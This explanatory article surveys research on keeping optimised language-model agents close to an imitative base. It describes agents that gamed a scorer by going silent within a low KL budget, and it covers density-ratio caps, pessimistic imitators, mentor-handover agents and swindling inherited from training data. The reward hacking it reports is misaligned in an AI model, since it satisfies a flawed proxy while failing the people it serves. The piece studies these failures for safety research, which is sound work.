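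The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. When the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. They therefore designed a network that enforced a total KL budget for the conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

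With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once both sides were silent, the base model predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agents used nearly all of their budget to move towards the same behaviour, with moderate success.

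The 20-nat teacher beat the base model in only 11% of GPT-3.5's pairwise comparisons of conversations, and the 10-nat teacher in only 15%. The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The 20-nat teacher gave empty replies more often than before, and the 10-nat teacher about as often. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation.

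It is less clear that imitation errors caused the silence. Even with a perfect imitator, a budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator does with a probability above about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think that teachers in real conversations go silent less often than this, so they guess that the agents were more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data. But they did not measure how often teachers go silent, and the 10-nat agents were silent only part of the time, which requires less divergence than constant silence.

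They also acknowledge that the experiment does not test the whole theory. The theorem relies on score maximisation itself having a short description, whereas silence is simple for reasons other than maximising the score. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and neither it nor the training was strong enough to produce the failure the theorem describes. The experiment does show that optimisation can steer a real predictive model into a simple pattern while keeping the KL divergence low.

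### Whether another bound would help

Density-ratio caps and chi-squared bounds share KL's weakness. In the proof, no sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the high-scoring generator as under the imitator, so that generator satisfies a ratio cap of 2^Δ and has a chi-squared divergence below 2^Δ. With Δ at 20 bits, both limits are about a million. Total variation, unlike KL, obeys the triangle inequality, but it is too weak to control rare behaviour even with a perfect base.

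A tighter cap can still help, because it limits the probability of a dangerous behaviour to at most 1/q times the probability the imitator wrongly gave it. A cap of 100 is useful if the imitator's probability is one in a million, but much less useful if it is one in a thousand.

The cap must also apply to everything the agent does over its lifetime, and the relevant probability is the chance that the imitator, acting alone, would ever behave dangerously. If the imitator meets a million new situations and has an independent one-in-a-million chance of behaving dangerously in each, that probability is 63%, and a cap of 100 guarantees nothing. A developer would need to know that the imitator's lifetime probability is far below q, but that probability depends on situations nobody has observed.

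Density ratios do have one useful property here, because they multiply:

π/τ = (π/p₀) × (p₀/τ).

If the imitator never makes any output more than C times as likely as the trusted people do, a cap of 1/q relative to the imitator implies a cap of C/q relative to those people, and KL(π‖τ) is at most KL(π‖p₀) + ln C. If C were small, either limit on drift from the imitator would also limit drift from the trusted people. Ordinary imitation training does not guarantee a small C, and in the button example C is infinite.

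A chi-squared guarantee for preference training can similarly fail if the base distribution does not match the distribution of the replies that people compared. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes PEPO, which uses an ensemble large enough to guarantee pessimism. PEPO outperformed DPO on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and also did well with 34 billion. It addresses the problem of not knowing the data distribution, but it does not make an imitator's probabilities safe in new situations.

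### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a base that never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so that C is at most 1. They take this idea from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

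A model belongs to the plausible set if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true demonstrator has prior weight w, the chance that the set ever excludes it is at most α/w. As long as the set includes the true demonstrator, the imitator gives every action at most the probability that the demonstrator does. Any generator that stays within a KL budget or ratio cap relative to the imitator then stays within the same limit relative to the demonstrator.

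In a toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the pattern of recommendations is clearly wrong. There are 531,441 possible demonstrators. For one recommendation, the leading model's probability was 22% and the lowest probability among the plausible models was 11%, so the imitator used 11%. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, the imitator queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

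The theorem guarantees much less about how often the imitator queries the demonstrator than the example suggests. It bounds the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, so queries become rare but may never stop. With equal prior weights and the example's α of 10⁻¹⁴, that bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be one of the models, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person, and a suitable α depends on a prior weight that nobody knows.

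There is also no practical way to compute this imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where failure could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits what a superhuman system can do.

A reader made that point in an online discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues. Another comment suggested that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour may be too. The reply was that rewards can be a guide in more situations than behaviour can, because people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if no person would have taken the steps it required. A further comment compared the odd but low-KL conversations to adversarial examples, which are images that look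 normal but have been altered slightly to fool a classifier. No commenter offered a test that would settle the matter.

Later theoretical work takes a similarly cautious approach. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, search for hypotheses that are both cautious and plausible, as a possible basis for guardrails. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the requirement to stay close to an imitator. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a very low reward of −L possible. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted average reward falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.3% chance of receiving −L permanently is enough to trigger the handover.

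In familiar situations, the agent has learned that such losses are unlikely and can pursue its objective freely. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its optimising part is never the first to trigger a sufficiently simple kind of event. These results allow more freedom than a KL limit, but they depend on safe mentors and concern an idealised agent that no computer can run.

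### Harm already in the data

Even a perfect imitator of the data doesn't protect against harm that the data contain. Cohen and colleagues' result covers only behaviour that the demonstrators never attempt. It doesn't require the demonstrators to be good in every respect, but if they do something occasionally, the generator may do it more often.

Suppose that one writer in a thousand is a swindler, and the base model imitates all the writers perfectly. The base then gives every text at least a thousandth of the probability that the swindlers give it. A generator that always imitates the swindlers therefore has a divergence from the base of at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the conversation is. If only swindlers write swindles, capping the generator's density ratio to the base at 100 would limit swindles to 10% of its texts. The pessimistic imitator does not prevent swindling, because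 swindling is part of the distribution it imitates.

Filtering the data makes a cap much more effective, but does less for a KL limit. If a developer removes 99% of the swindlers and the model learns the new frequencies exactly, the same cap limits swindles to 0.1%, while the KL divergence needed to swindle every time rises only from 6.9 to 11.5 nats. Removing every swindler would not guarantee a swindling probability of zero, because the model would then have to generalise to behaviour it had never seen.

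### Imitators that are too certain

An imitator can also assign too little probability to unfamiliar actions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their base policies were neural networks that predicted an average action and a variance for each state. The variance reflected how much the experts' actions differed near the demonstrations, but it collapsed towards zero away from them, where the networks had the least information.

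This makes the KL penalty vary widely for the same difference in actions. If the generator and the base have the same standard deviation σ and their average actions differ by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). When m is 0.3, the divergence is 4.5 nats if σ is 0.1 and 450 nats if σ is 0.01. The penalty then forces the robot to copy the base most closely in unfamiliar states, where σ is smallest and the base's actions may be poor.

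Rudner and colleagues fixed a base whose average actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. Lower variances made the penalty and the training gradients explode, and learning slowed or collapsed. *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, a theoretical paper from 2023, assumes a minimum probability to control KL divergences. But in the robot experiments, setting a minimum variance was not enough.

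Rudner and colleagues got better results by measuring uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data. On a door-opening task, they compared base policies with different variances but the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. Policies trained with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100% success, while those trained with variances from neural networks, including ensembles, reached at most 20% and later declined. The Gaussian process made training up to four times slower with 15,000 data points, and language models learn from far more data.

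The improvement came from a base distribution that was more uncertain in new situations, but in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the optimiser exploits that same uncertainty. Whether the uncertainty helps or harms depends on the reward. On the door task, the robot was rewarded only for opening the door, so exploring more freely helped it find better actions. If the reward is a flawed proxy, a wider base distribution also gives the generator more room to exploit the flaws. The pessimistic imitator instead hands unfamiliar decisions to a person. This is safer if that person knows what to do, but it would be slow over the 100,000 steps the robot took to learn to open the door.
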